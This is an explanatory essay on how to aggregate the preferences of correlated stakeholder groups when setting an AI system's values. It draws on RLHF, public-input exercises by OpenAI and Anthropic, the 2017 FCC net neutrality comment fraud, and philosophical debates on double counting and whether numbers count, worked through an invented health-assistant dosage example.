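# How to aggregate the preferences of correlated stakeholder groups when setting an AI system's values

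## Who are the stakeholders in an AI system's values, and when are they correlated?

A company that releases a general-purpose AI model has to decide how the model behaves by default, including what it refuses, which cautions it adds, and whether it takes a side on a disputed question. The large developers now write many of these decisions down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a constitution, a written list of principles for training or steering a model. According to *Claude's Constitution*, people outside the company and several Claude models contributed to the text.

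Outside contributors disagree, so someone has to combine their views. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has many procedures for this. Most involve counting, which is harder to do fairly when contributors resemble one another. Suppose six branches of one medical association send a developer nearly identical submissions. Counting each in full gives the association six votes, but if the six count as one, members of five branches could object that they have lost their say. Whether such near-duplicates should count in full, share weight or count for less depends on who the contributors are and why they agree, which can't be learned from a tally of submissions.

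Some choices don't require aggregating preferences because each user can have a different setting. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Aggregation is still needed for the defaults and limits that users share.

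### Where outside preferences enter a model

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies decisions that outsiders could share in at every stage of an AI system's development, from whether to build the system to which data sources it draws on after release. It defines stakeholders as everyone a system affects, including the general public, but this broad definition does not settle who gets a ballot. For counting, the useful notion is the stakeholder unit, which is whatever casts one ballot in a given scheme. It may be a person, an organisation, a group, or a model standing in for people.

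The most routine channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers by how much people seem to like them, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure behaves roughly like the Borda count, an old voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable. The usual loss function adds up one term per comparison, and each term records which answer won but not who chose it. Each comparison therefore counts as one vote, and an annotator who labels a thousand pairs gets a thousand votes. Near-duplicate votes arise both because one person repeats the same taste and because one crowdwork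 platform recruits people of similar background and gives them all the same guidelines.

When people vote on a constitution, each stakeholder is an individual. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, members of the American public voted on short statements that might become principles. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a standing US council of 100 randomly selected citizens. The council would choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions, and certain federal contracts would go only to models that adhere to one of them. Some council members would hold similar views because they share a religion, a party or a newspaper. How well the size of such a group reflects public opinion depends on how the members were selected. Twenty like-minded people in a random sample of 100 represent roughly a fifth of the country, whereas twenty among 100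 volunteers may all have come from one active mailing list.

Consultation with experts and organisations is harder to describe as voting. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's constitution, including two law teachers who later sat on the same Harvard panel, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic also invited 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders to advise on Claude's moral development, and a rabbi to discuss the constitution, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*. It is unclear whether a Catholic leader in that group should count as one individual or as a representative of the Church. On some questions, the 15 leaders might give closer to two distinct answers than 15. Because reviewers give comments rather than votes, whoever redrafts the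 document has to judge how much weight each comment gets, and a point that five reviewers make will probably get more weight than a point that one makes.

Organisations will keep taking part in these exercises because most members of the public lack the technical knowledge to comment on how a model works. For this reason, Bachmann and colleagues suggest advocacy groups and regulators as intermediaries. But organisations' branches, coalitions, shared funders and template letters all produce near-identical submissions.

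Models can also supply preferences. A developer can ask a model to rank answers against a set of principles, or prompt it to respond as a retired farmer or a night nurse would. The unit being counted is then one run of a model, or one described persona, and extra copies cost almost nothing. Runs of one model differ only in the prompt and some randomness, so a thousand simulated respondents may reflect only one model's idea of how a thousand people would answer. Models from different companies can also share errors, because they often learn from overlapping data.

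### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI combined several of these channels in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, and gave reasons. Participants had to read English but could explain themselves in their native language. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

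OpenAI built a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, to rank the same four answers according to the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. They agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside, without a vote on the Spec's wording.

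OpenAI's process starts with individual participants but does not end with a count of their votes. OpenAI carried forward preferences that were shared across the crowd, and it did not take the final proposals back to the participants. This is a weakness when stakeholders are correlated, because a view that is common among English readers who opt in to such studies can be mistaken for general agreement. OpenAI names the language requirement as a source of selection bias, but its published method has no step that measures how similar the participants were.

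In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used the same pool of people, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Sixteen raters therefore give a criterion only twice the weight that one rater would with the same mean rating. The formula reduces the influence of additional raters equally whether they reached their views separately or copied them from each other. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues concede that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool.

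They tested the scores on new answers, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. They also made a single crowd ranking by averaging the position each person gave an answer, and the scores ordered about 75% of pairs in that ranking correctly. Some of the difference comes from averaging out noise. Some may come from averaging out minority opinion, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributes.

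Newer exercises are larger or more open, but neither quality makes the participants more representative. OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. It invited comments on the values and trade-offs in its October 2026 revision, as Infobae reported. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents that revision as a reorganisation around five values. An open invitation has no sampling frame, so one organised campaign can submit many comments. Anthropic gathered the views of nearly 81,000 Claude users in a study that its *Societal Impacts* lists under March 2026. The study asked about their uses, hopes and fears rather than which principle to adopt, and every participant used the same product.

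### Nine organisations and a health assistant

In a small invented case for comparing methods, a developer is setting the default for how a health assistant responds to questions about medicine dosages. The assistant could refuse (A), answer with cautions (B), or answer fully (C). Nine organisations advise the developer, and each assigns every option a utility from 1 to 10.

| Organisations | Number | A: refuse | B: answer with cautions | C: answer fully |
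|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (near-identical bodies) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The example assumes that utilities are comparable across bodies, so a 7 from a Q body represents as much good as a 7 from a P body would, and a three-point gap is equally large wherever it occurs. Much of voting theory avoids this assumption by using only rankings, but averaging ratings across people, as Hitzig and colleagues do, requires something like it. The six P bodies have identical numbers to simplify the calculation, though real ones would differ slightly.

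An aggregation rule turns many ballots, such as the nine in this table, into one decision, ranking, reward function or set of principles. A developer can use one without choosing it. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the loss functions in many machine-learning systems already act as aggregation rules, often without anyone examining the values built into them.

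Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when stakeholders trade ballots. A rule that satisfies it can give similar stakeholders less weight only if the discount depends on the ballots and not on who cast them. For example, a rule that looks only at the ballots and removes duplicates satisfies anonymity, but a rule that gives each branch of one association a sixth of a vote violates it, because the result can change if a branch and an outsider trade ballots. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is a sensible requirement for AI systems, since people whom a system affects more may deserve more weight, and since a system that ignores everybody satisfies it trivially.

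Correlation is the degree to which knowing one unit's ballot helps to predict another's. In the example, anyone who has seen one P ballot can fill in the other five. Units count as near-duplicates only if their ballots match, or almost match, across the questions asked, so sharing a category is not enough. Bachmann and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. Its ten stakeholders include eight educational institutions, each of which wants its own agenda to feature prominently. The eight would presumably vote the same way on whether the chatbot should mention educational institutions, but they would disagree about which one it should mention first.

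Matching ballots can also have different causes that would produce the same numbers in the table. The P bodies might have shared interests, if they are six regional patients' groups with separate memberships that all worry about the same kind of accident. They might have shared evidence, if their staff all read the same review of overdose cases. Or they might be under common control, if a single head office filled in all six forms.

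Which cause of correlation matters depends on whether the developer treats a ballot as a claim, which states what the voter wants or stands to gain or lose, or as evidence, which is a fallible judgement about which answer is right. If ballots are claims, six patients' groups with separate members seem to count as six sets of people with something at stake, even if they all want the same thing. If ballots are evidence and all six groups relied on the same review, their ballots look much less like six separate findings. Developers using RLHF treat ballots as evidence by default. They take conflicting picks to be noisy observations of one underlying truth, as Halpern and colleagues describe. Many deployments keep only the majority label. That is reasonable if annotators are trying to spot an arithmetic mistake, but much less so if they disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss abortion.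 Many real ballots are a mix of claim and evidence. R's 10 for answering with cautions could mean that its members need the information, that its experts expect this policy to prevent the most harm, or both.

### Copies of voters and copies of options

Copying a stakeholder adds a row to the table for one more voter, and copying an option adds a column. Duplication invariance requires that adding an exact copy of a stakeholder unit, such as a seventh P body, leave the result unchanged. Independence of clones requires that adding a near-copy of an option, such as a refusal in gentler words, leave the result essentially unchanged.

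Most technical work on "clones" in AI alignment concerns near-identical answers. Language models tend to produce the same substantive answer in many wordings, and the number of wordings in a training set reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preference. Halpern and colleagues explain that this number can still change a reward model's scores. They survey a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues that starts with a measure of distance between answers. When a near-copy of an answer is added, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and the rewards of unrelated answers should barely change. The citizens' council that Frazier proposes could face the same problem if a company submitted three slightly reworded versions of one constitution.

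The justification for these remedies does not extend to voters, because merging two voters can erase one person's claim or a second, independently reached judgement. Merging two paraphrases carries neither risk, since a paraphrase has no interests or knowledge of its own.

In practice the two kinds of copy can overlap. Participants in the CoVal study could write their own criteria, and each of these was rated only by its author. Suppose sixteen people want an answer to include real-world examples and would each rate that demand at 8. If they all rate one ready-made criterion, it adds 8 × 16^(1/4) = 16 to the raw score of an answer that satisfies it. If each of them writes the demand in different words, the sixteen criteria add 8 each, or 128 in total, which is eight times as much for the same wish from the same people. Milder cases do occur. For a prompt about universal basic income, Hitzig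 and colleagues print at least four criteria that ask in different words for evidence from places that have tried it. Their shorter version has one such criterion. In that version, the number of people who asked for a criterion doesn't affect the final score, because every criterion that survives the pruning counts equally.

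## What does the double-counting objection say?

If the developer of the health assistant averages the nine organisations' ratings, refusal wins. Its ratings add up to 65, against 60 for answering with cautions and 30 for answering fully. Each P ballot gives refusal four more points than cautions, while the Q and R ballots together give cautions 19 more points than refusal, so refusal needs at least five P ballots to win. With four, it loses by 45 to 48. A member of a Q body who thinks the six P bodies are really one has good reason to object, and will probably call this double counting.

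Written out as an argument, the objection looks like this:

1. Everyone should have equal weight in the decision.
2. When near-duplicate stakeholders each cast a full ballot, something enters the tally more than once.
3. Whatever enters the tally more than once has more than equal weight.
4. So near-duplicate stakeholders should not each cast a full ballot.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the "something" in premise 2 is. Premise 1 is about people, so the conclusion follows fairly directly if the same person or the same person's interests are counted twice, but not if only the same opinion is. Giving opinions equal weight would make an opinion with one supporter count as much as an opinion with a million, so the people who hold them would not have equal weight.

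The double-counting objection may be any of four complaints. First, one person may have cast several ballots, as when an employee at a P head office fills in all six forms. Second, one person may belong to several P bodies that each vote on her behalf. Third, people may vote for the sake of others, so that some interests are counted once through the people who have them and again through their friends. Fourth, one association may have split itself into six to get six ballots. If the P bodies are instead six patients' groups with no members in common, and each member wants refusal for their own sake, none of these complaints applies.

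### One person, many ballots

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. That leaves roughly four million genuine comments.

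Most of the fake comments came from two sources. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal, for which large internet providers paid marketing firms more than $4 million, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. Both sides had fake support, so the FCC could not have corrected the count by discounting one side.

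The marketing firms had agreed to find real supporters, but ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* describes how some copied the details of people who had signed up on marketing sites and sent comments in their names without their consent. One firm took names and addresses from a data breach, and another used a text-generation program to write over a million comments. The Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud. A developer that asks advocacy groups to collect responses runs a similar risk, since a group can unknowingly pass on invented ballots.

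Identity checks help with this, but a weak check would have missed much of the fraud. According to the Center for Public Integrity, 94% of the email addresses in one batch of 1.9 million comments belonged to victims of a single data breach. A check that only confirmed that each address belonged to a real person would have passed nearly all of these. Emailing each owner to confirm the comment would have worked better, although someone who controls thousands of throwaway addresses can confirm them all. A developer that wants one ballot per person has to verify people, which costs money and reduces participation. People without documents can't take part, and others won't want their legal name next to their views on abortion.

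Even perfect verification only establishes that each ballot came from a different person. It can't show whether an annotator pasted in a chatbot's answer, or whether the heads of six verified P branches all wrote what head office told them to. (Some voting rules attack the problem from the other end and try to ensure that extra identities gain their owner nothing.)

Matching text is a poor substitute for verifying that commenters are real. The 2017 fraud was discovered because it was relatively crude, and *AIs and Fake Comments* (Schneier on Security, 2021) warned that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. A filter that deletes similar submissions would now let through a million fakes with varied wording, and it would delete comments from real people who signed a template letter because they agreed with it.

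Random sampling avoids much of this because the developer chooses whom to ask. If it draws 1,000 names from a register of ten million people, each person has a one in 10,000 chance of being drawn, and campaigning doesn't improve those odds. But people who care strongly about the topic may accept the invitation more often, and sampled people can still have a chatbot answer the questionnaire. The draw is also only as fair as the register. There may be no suitable register of organisations, since a movement with 60 registered bodies has ten times the chance of a movement with six, however many members each has.

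How much harm fake ballots do depends on how the developer uses them. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm over the FCC case overwrought and argues that it rests on a misunderstanding of what public comments on regulations are for. The argument has some merit. An agency that reads comments for facts and arguments learns nothing from the millionth copy of a letter, whether or not a real person sent it, and the same is true of a developer that reads submissions for their reasons. But if the developer averages ratings, or trains a reward model on every comparison, each extra ballot moves the result. A fake sent in a real person's name also wrongs that person however the developer uses it, since it can put her on record for a view she rejects.

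### One person in several groups

Double counting can happen without fraud, because people can belong to more than one organisation. Suppose two organisations have 1,000 members each, and 600 people belong to both. Together they represent 1,000 + 1,000 − 600 = 1,400 people. If the developer weights each organisation by its membership, their combined weight is 2,000, because the 600 shared members are counted twice.

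| Members | People | Weight if both bodies count all their members | Weight if each person splits one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the first body | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Only in the second body | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| In both bodies | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Total | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The 600 shared members make up 43% of the people but have 60% of the weight. This is double counting in the strict sense, and the remedy is to split each person's vote equally among the organisations she belongs to, so that a member of *k* of the bodies the developer consults gives each one 1/*k* of a vote. Each body in the example then has a weight of 700, with 400 from its unshared members and 300 from the shared ones. If the developer also consults a third body with 1,000 members of its own, the first two bodies' combined share falls from 67% to 58% under this remedy.

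An equal split is only a default, and members could choose their own split. If all 600 gave their whole vote to the first body, it would have a weight of 1,000 and the second would have 400, for the same total of 1,400.

A developer can't detect this kind of double counting by looking for similar ballots. A nurse may belong to a union and a patients' group that want opposite things from a health assistant, so she is counted once on each side. Two groups with no members in common may submit identical ballots. A discount based on similarity would leave the nurse's two votes at full weight and reduce the weight of people who had only one.

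In the health-assistant example, suppose that each of the nine bodies has 1,000 members and that only the P bodies share members. The P bodies could represent anywhere from 1,000 people, if their lists are identical, to 6,000, if their lists don't overlap. If the developer counts each person once, and every member agrees with the ratings of the bodies she belongs to, refusal beats answering with cautions only when the P bodies have more than 4,750 distinct members. This result depends on both assumptions. Many people join a professional association for the insurance and never read its policy papers, and splitting their votes correctly doesn't make the association's ballot reflect their preferences any better.

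The developer could make the correction without complete membership lists by surveying a sample of each body's members and asking how many of the other bodies they belong to. People on two lists are twice as likely to be drawn, so the developer should give their answers half the weight.

### One group, divided into more units

A group can also gain weight without anyone appearing twice. For example, an association of 6,000 people could register six branches of 1,000 each as separate organisations. If every organisation gets one ballot, the branches get six in total, while an undivided association of the same size gets one. Each member of the divided association then has six times the influence of a member of the undivided one.

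The objection is to giving each organisation one ballot when organisations can choose to split or merge. The effect on their weight is the same whatever their motive. Branches that have existed for a century get the same bonus as branches registered last week, and two Q bodies that merged to save on rent would lose half their combined weight.

Weighting by membership removes the bonus from splitting, because six bodies of 1,000 members count the same as one body of 6,000, but the objector may not get the result she hoped for. If the P association has 6,000 members and each Q or R body has 1,000, refusal still wins on a count of people, whereas it would lose if the association had a single ballot. If each Q or R body has 2,000 members, answering with cautions wins. Because the P association divided itself, the developer can't trust the number six, but it doesn't follow that the right number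 is one.

Membership doesn't help with units that have no members, such as regulators or runs of a language model. For these units, the developer has to decide what counts as one group, and that decision will affect everyone's weight.

### Votes on other people's behalf

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a fair tally of preferences would leave some out. He distinguished people's personal preferences, which concern their own goods and liberties, from their external preferences, which concern what other people get. He thought that counting external preferences violates the principle that governments must treat all citizens with equal concern and respect. In his example, some people want a swimming pool to use, and neighbours who don't swim support them. Dworkin called counting the neighbours' support a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart,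 another legal philosopher, set out and attacked the argument in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), which appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992).

In a hypothetical case, ten people with chronic pain want the health assistant to give them full answers about doses. Each has a sister who will never use it but votes the same way for the patient's sake. Fifteen other people want it to refuse such questions in their own homes. If each patient has as much at stake as each of the fifteen, full answers would benefit ten people at the expense of fifteen, yet they win the vote by 20 to 15.

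Hart denied that anyone counts twice in cases like this. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one, and an equal vote would fix that. The swimmer and the neighbour each have one preference, and each preference counts once. Leaving out the neighbour's would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad. Hart also pointed to the 1967 reform of English law on homosexuality, where the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have decided the outcome. He could not see how the reform's opponents, who also wanted to decide how other people lived, could complain that the procedure had treated them unequally.

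Whether Dworkin or Hart is right depends on what the developer wants the total to measure. If it measures opinions, Hart is right, since each sister has one. If it measures how much people stand to gain or lose, Dworkin is right, since the patients' interests are counted twice.

A model of sympathy that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881 makes the difference exact. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, use a version of it to study donations. Person *i* gets a personal benefit u_i from a decision but acts on a broader total:

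û_i = α_i1·u_1 + α_i2·u_2 + … + α_in·u_n

Here α_ij is how much person *i* cares about person *j*'s benefit, and α_ii is normally 1. Miller and colleagues measure social welfare by adding up only the personal benefits, partly to avoid double-counting. They prove that one formula for matching donations leads to overspending when people also give for others' sake.

If a developer adds up ballots that report û, person *j*'s benefit has a weight of α_1j + α_2j + … + α_nj, which is the total concern that everyone, herself included, has for her. Each patient in the example has a weight of 2, and each of the fifteen others has a weight of 1. Because equal weights leave the ranking of options unchanged, concern for others distorts the result only when some people receive more of it than others. The distortion favours people with many friends.

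The same sum helps with hostile preferences, where Hart's reply is weaker. He argued that when a majority votes to deny a minority some liberty, nobody's preference is counted twice, so the double-counting charge fails. He concluded that any remaining complaint must be about what the majority wants, such as a denial of liberty, and not about the fact that its preferences concern other people. He is right that this isn't double counting. But if we let α be negative to represent hostility, which Miller and colleagues do not, a person whom ten others dislike at −0.1 each has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0. Her interests have dropped out of a total that was meant to include everyone's equally, which looks like a fault in the procedure as well as in the majority.

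Hart preferred to protect important liberties directly because he thought some were too precious to depend on how many people supported them. He thought they also needed protection from personal preferences, since people may want to suppress speech that threatens their prosperity or security. Dworkin thought that practical politics often can't separate personal preferences from external ones, so he would make a right of any liberty that external preferences were likely to defeat. Hart objected that people would then have fewer rights as their society grew more tolerant. Both positions suggest that a developer worried about hostile votes should guarantee some protections regardless of the vote, such as equally good answers for members of every religion. Reweighting similar voters would be a clumsy way to get the same result.

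### Moral convictions

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, also excluded external preferences from the sum of utilities, but he gave people's concern for others a different role. As Heath (1988) explains, Harsanyi held that each person has both personal and moral preferences, and that judgements about social welfare must rest on the moral ones. A moral preference is what someone favours when she gives everyone's interests equal weight, and she reaches it by adding up people's personal preferences.

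Schemes for setting an AI system's values mostly ask people to judge what the system should do for others as well as themselves. Members of a citizens' council choose a constitution for everybody, and OpenAI's participants ranked answers to questions that other people might ask. When a developer lets users set the style of their own answers, it also removes some of the most purely personal preferences from the vote. If the developer then discarded every external preference, it would have little left to count and would lose impartial votes as well as partisan ones.

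Sorting the ballots one by one wouldn't work well either. According to Hart, Dworkin treated a white man's wish for segregated company as external when it rests on prejudice against black people, but treated a white applicant's wish to keep black applicants out of law school to improve his own chances as personal. So the developer would have to know the reasons behind people's preferences, and the filter would admit some selfish reasons for excluding others while rejecting the sisters' compassion. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* about an earlier essay of Dworkin's, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that the case for welfare programmes, or for any charity, has to rest on external preferences. Poor people's own preferences may support welfare programmes, but this doesn't help anyone without a ballot. If no children take part in the consultation on dosage questions, their interests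 reach the developer only through adults who care about them.

Moral convictions also affect numbers that look like measures of benefit. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* calls a related difficulty the "wrong kind of preference" problem. Someone may prefer one life history to another for moral reasons unrelated to well-being, and her preference then doesn't show which history contains more well-being. Body R's 10 for answering with cautions could have the same problem. If it expresses a principle about informed consent, adding it to a patient's 10 for pain relief combines a moral conviction with a benefit.

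The developer could ask people separately how the assistant should respond when they use it themselves and how it should respond to everyone by default. Answers to the first question are closer to claims, and the developer can add them up without the sisters' votes. Answers to the second are judgements, and a judgement about what patients should get doesn't repeat the patient's own claim. People will still let one answer influence the other, but the developer would know whether it had asked for a claim or a judgement, which it can't know from a single rating.

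### Different people who agree

Now suppose the developer has checked and found that the six P bodies are separate organisations with 6,000 separate members, that nobody at a head office filled in the forms, and that the members want refusal for their own households. Their ballots are still as similar as they were at the start. A Q member can still complain that the P bodies always win, but she can't say that anyone has been counted twice. Hart's reply to the losers of a fair vote applies to her, which is that there are too few of them and they may win next time if they persuade more people.

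Hart also warned that prejudice can turn a majority into a bloc that no longer listens, and that a despised minority may then have no fair chance to argue its case. Equal votes don't prevent this. But it would be just as unfair if the majority's ballots differed in many small ways, so similarity is the wrong thing to penalise.

Organised campaigns are a harder case, but here too it matters whether real people agreed. The broadband campaign passed off industry-directed comments as "genuine, unpaid public support", a phrase that The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* quotes from the Attorney General's office. If 8.5 million people had really read the message and chosen to sign it, they would still count as 8.5 million people, though the money behind the campaign would be a reason to ask how well they understood the issue and whether the other side could afford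 to reach as many.

The double-counting objection therefore depends on a fact about who filled in the form, who belongs to which body, who split from whom, or whose benefit a vote reflects. A high correlation between ballots is a good reason to look for such a fact. If the developer finds none, anyone who still wants to discount the P bodies needs a different argument, either that people with the same interests each deserve less weight or that their agreement is weak evidence.

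## Should people with the same interests each count for less?

A patient who fears an accidental overdose has the same reason to want the health assistant to refuse whether or not 6,000 others share her fear. If her ballot is a claim, it represents what she stands to gain or lose, which doesn't depend on how other people vote. This is the basic case for giving people with the same interests full weight each. The case is incomplete, because treating people as equals doesn't by itself settle how much a large group of them should count for.

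### From equal people to larger totals

Harsanyi's best-known result supplies the arithmetic. Suppose that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, that the group's ranking does the same, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = w_1·u_1 + w_2·u_2 + … + w_n·u_n

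Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the theorem doesn't fix the weights. If someone has to set the weights before seeing any ballots, anonymity requires them to be equal, because with unequal weights the total could change when two people swapped utilities. But a supporter of discounting can let the weights depend on the ballots, so that ten people with the same ballot each get a weight of one tenth. Anonymity permits this, so ruling it out requires the further premise that each additional person's claim adds as much as the previous person's.

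Philosophers have argued over a closely related premise since the 1970s. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, denied that she is obliged to save the five just because there are more of them. He thought losses to different people don't add up, just as many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that minor headaches can together be as bad as a migraine without being one. A person might reasonably decide that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty. Parfit also asked why someone who thinks a single person must feel the whole sum doesn't also think she must feel it at a single moment. On that view, a long illness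 would be no worse than its worst second. He ended, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, considers this too quick.

Muñoz separates anonymity from another property of majority rule, positive responsiveness, which means that one person's move towards an option breaks a tie in its favour. He compares Taurek's view to a unanimity rule, under which any dissenter can block a decision. That rule satisfies anonymity because it treats everyone alike, but it isn't positively responsive, because if one person out of 51 crosses over to join a lone dissenter, there is still no unanimity. The philosopher Frances Kamm had argued that equal treatment requires each person's preference to make a difference. Muñoz answers that some tie-breaking votes also make no difference under a two-thirds rule, and nobody thinks that rule treats voters as unequal.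 He conjectures that no theory-neutral argument can show whether numbers count.

When people disagree over two options, a rule that merges identical ballots leaves one ballot on each side. The result is a tie, and a voter can break it by switching only if she was the last person on her side. So anyone who wants identical claims to count only once has adopted something very close to Taurek's position. But Taurek would also deny that fifty people with fifty different complaints outweigh one person with an equally bad one. A developer who lets numbers decide among people who differ, but not among people who are alike, therefore needs a different reason from Taurek's.

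A milder discount, such as weighting each group by the square root of its size, avoids this objection because larger groups still outweigh smaller ones. But the first person with a given interest then adds 1 to the total, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth adds 0.05, even though an overdose is as bad for the hundredth patient as for the first. Muñoz may be right that no neutral argument would convince Taurek, but a developer who averages people's ratings has already accepted Parfit's view that the numbers count.

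### The people behind the nine ballots

If people are what count, the developer needs to know how many of them each organisation represents. Here are the average utilities in the health-assistant example under two assumptions about membership, where every member agrees with the ratings of her organisation and nobody belongs to more than one:

| Option | P 70%, Q 20%, R 10% of people | P 40%, Q 40%, R 20% of people |
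|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| B: answer with cautions | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| C: answer fully | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The 7.5 for refusal, for instance, is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3. Refusal wins in one case and finishes last in the other, yet the nine ballots are identical in both, so we can't tell from them whether the P bodies deserve the two thirds of the weight they get when each body casts one vote. If the P bodies have 70% of the people, they are slightly underrepresented, and a discount would make that worse. If they have 40%, they get far too much weight, but the reason is their share of the people and not their agreement with each other. If the six bodies had the same members and disagreed about everything, their combined share should still be 40%.

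Membership may be the wrong basis for weighting the organisations, since most people who would ask the assistant about doses belong to no patients' group. The developer could instead survey a random sample of likely users and ask which organisation's position is closest to their own. The organisations would still help work out the positions, but the survey would determine their weights.

### When members disagree with one another

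An organisation's members don't all agree with it, and a single vote doesn't show how many of them dissent. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) worked out how much such a vote should count. They mainly applied their work to the European Union, where one minister votes in the Council for a whole country, but the reasoning applies to any group with one representative.

They consider a choice between the status quo and a change. They call a voting rule efficient if it maximizes the expected sum of everyone's utilities when only the representatives' votes are visible. For simplicity, suppose everyone has the same amount at stake. If 62% of a group's members favour yes and 38% favour no, the surplus in favour of yes is 24% of the membership. The representative votes yes in many situations with different margins, and the efficient weight of that vote is the expected surplus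 across them. The change passes if the yes votes' total weight exceeds a threshold, which is half the weight of all votes when people gain as much from a change they like as they lose from one they don't.

For example, three people might each be equally likely to favour yes or no, with a representative who follows the majority. If they decide independently, four of the eight equally likely patterns produce a yes vote. All three people favour yes in one of those four, a surplus of 3, and the split is two to one in the other three, a surplus of 1. The weight is the average surplus, (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. If the three always agree, every yes vote reflects a surplus of 3, so the weight is 3.

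The larger a group is, the more its weight depends on whether its members agree. A group of 100 has a weight of 100 if its members always agree and about 8 if their preferences are independent. Independent members tend to split almost evenly, and when 54 people get their way at the expense of 46, the group as a whole is only slightly better off.

Internal correlation therefore raises a group's weight, whereas a correlation discount would lower it. Suppose an organisation with 300 members unanimously favours refusal, and another with 1,000 members favours full answers by 62% to 38%. The smaller one should prevail, because its surplus (the majority minus the minority) is 300 members and the larger one's is 240. A representative who votes without regard to the members' wishes should have a weight near zero, however many members there are. A developer could estimate these weights by putting its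 questions to a sample of each organisation's members and measuring how often, and by what margin, they agree with the organisation's official vote.

Weighting groups by population can do worse than using efficient weights. Barberà and Jackson give an example with two groups of one person each and a third group of three independent people. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the third group decide everything, even when only two of its members support the outcome and the other three people in the population oppose it. With the efficient weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two groups that agree win. If each person gains 1 when her side wins and loses 1 when it doesn't, the expected total is 1.75 with the efficient weights and 1.5 with the population weights. But if the three people in the third group always agreed, the efficient weights would be 1, 1 and 3.

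### Blocks and square roots

Most groups fall between full agreement and independence. Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks decide independently. In this model, how much weight a country should get depends on how its blocks change as its population grows.

If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and its weight grows with the square root of its population when there are many blocks. With blocks of a million people, Germany's 83 blocks give it a weight of 7.3 and France's 59 give it 6.2, so Germany has 41% more people than France but about 18% more weight. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and weights are proportional to population.

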